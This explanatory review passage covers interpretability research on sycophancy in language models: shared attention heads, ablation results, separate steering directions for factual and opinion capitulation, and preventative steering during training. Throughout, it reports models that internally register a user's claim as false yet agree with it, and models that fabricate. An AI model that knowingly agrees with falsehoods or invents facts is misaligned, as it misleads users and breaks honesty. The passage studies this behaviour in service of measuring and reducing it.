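Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, identified the attention heads that respond most when a model reads a false statement and those that respond most when a user expresses a false belief. In each of twelve open models, 40 to 87% of the top heads were in both sets. Switching off the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised its rate of sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging statements barely changed (69% and 70%). The heads seem to carry a signal that something is wrong,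 which helps the model avoid agreeing with the user's false belief. When a model agrees anyway, it has registered the error and overridden it. The Bullshit Index is meant to measure this kind of gap between belief and claim from outside the model.

The shared heads persisted even after Meta's update from Llama 3.1 70B to Llama 3.3 70B cut sycophancy tenfold. Later training can evidently change what a model does with the signal without removing it. But Pandey studied false claims that the models could recognise, and a model that invents a trial of an obscure supplement may have no such signal to override.

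Sycophancy doesn't always have a single direction. When a user expressed an opinion instead of a factual error, Pandey found that many of the same attention heads were involved, but the direction was almost unrelated. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, found that the directions for giving in on facts and giving in on opinions had a cosine similarity of 0.84 in Gemma 3 12B but −0.11 in Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama, steering against the two directions separately reduced sycophancy about opinions to 7%, compared with 14% for a single combined direction. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) reports that sycophancy tests fell into two clusters in a small Llama model, and that probes transferred poorly between them. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) gives further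 reason not to assume that every such habit has a direction researchers can steer.

If giving in on facts and on opinions can have unrelated directions, we can't assume that fabrication and sycophancy share a direction in every model. The best evidence for a link is that amplifying neurons chosen because they predicted wrong trivia answers also made models give in to wrong corrections. This shows that some of the same parts are involved in both, but Pandey's results on opinions show that the same parts can do different things.

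A method that Grant and colleagues studied could provide a better test. If developers add a trait's steering vector while training a model on examples of that trait, then remove the vector afterwards, the model learns less of the trait. The vector has to match the trait fairly closely. When the researchers trained a model on malicious replies, adding a sycophancy vector left 95% of the malice it would otherwise have learned. Grant and colleagues have vectors for both sycophancy and hallucination, so they could run the same experiment with that pair. If adding the sycophancy vector kept a model from learning to hallucinate, that would be good evidence that the two traits share a mechanism.
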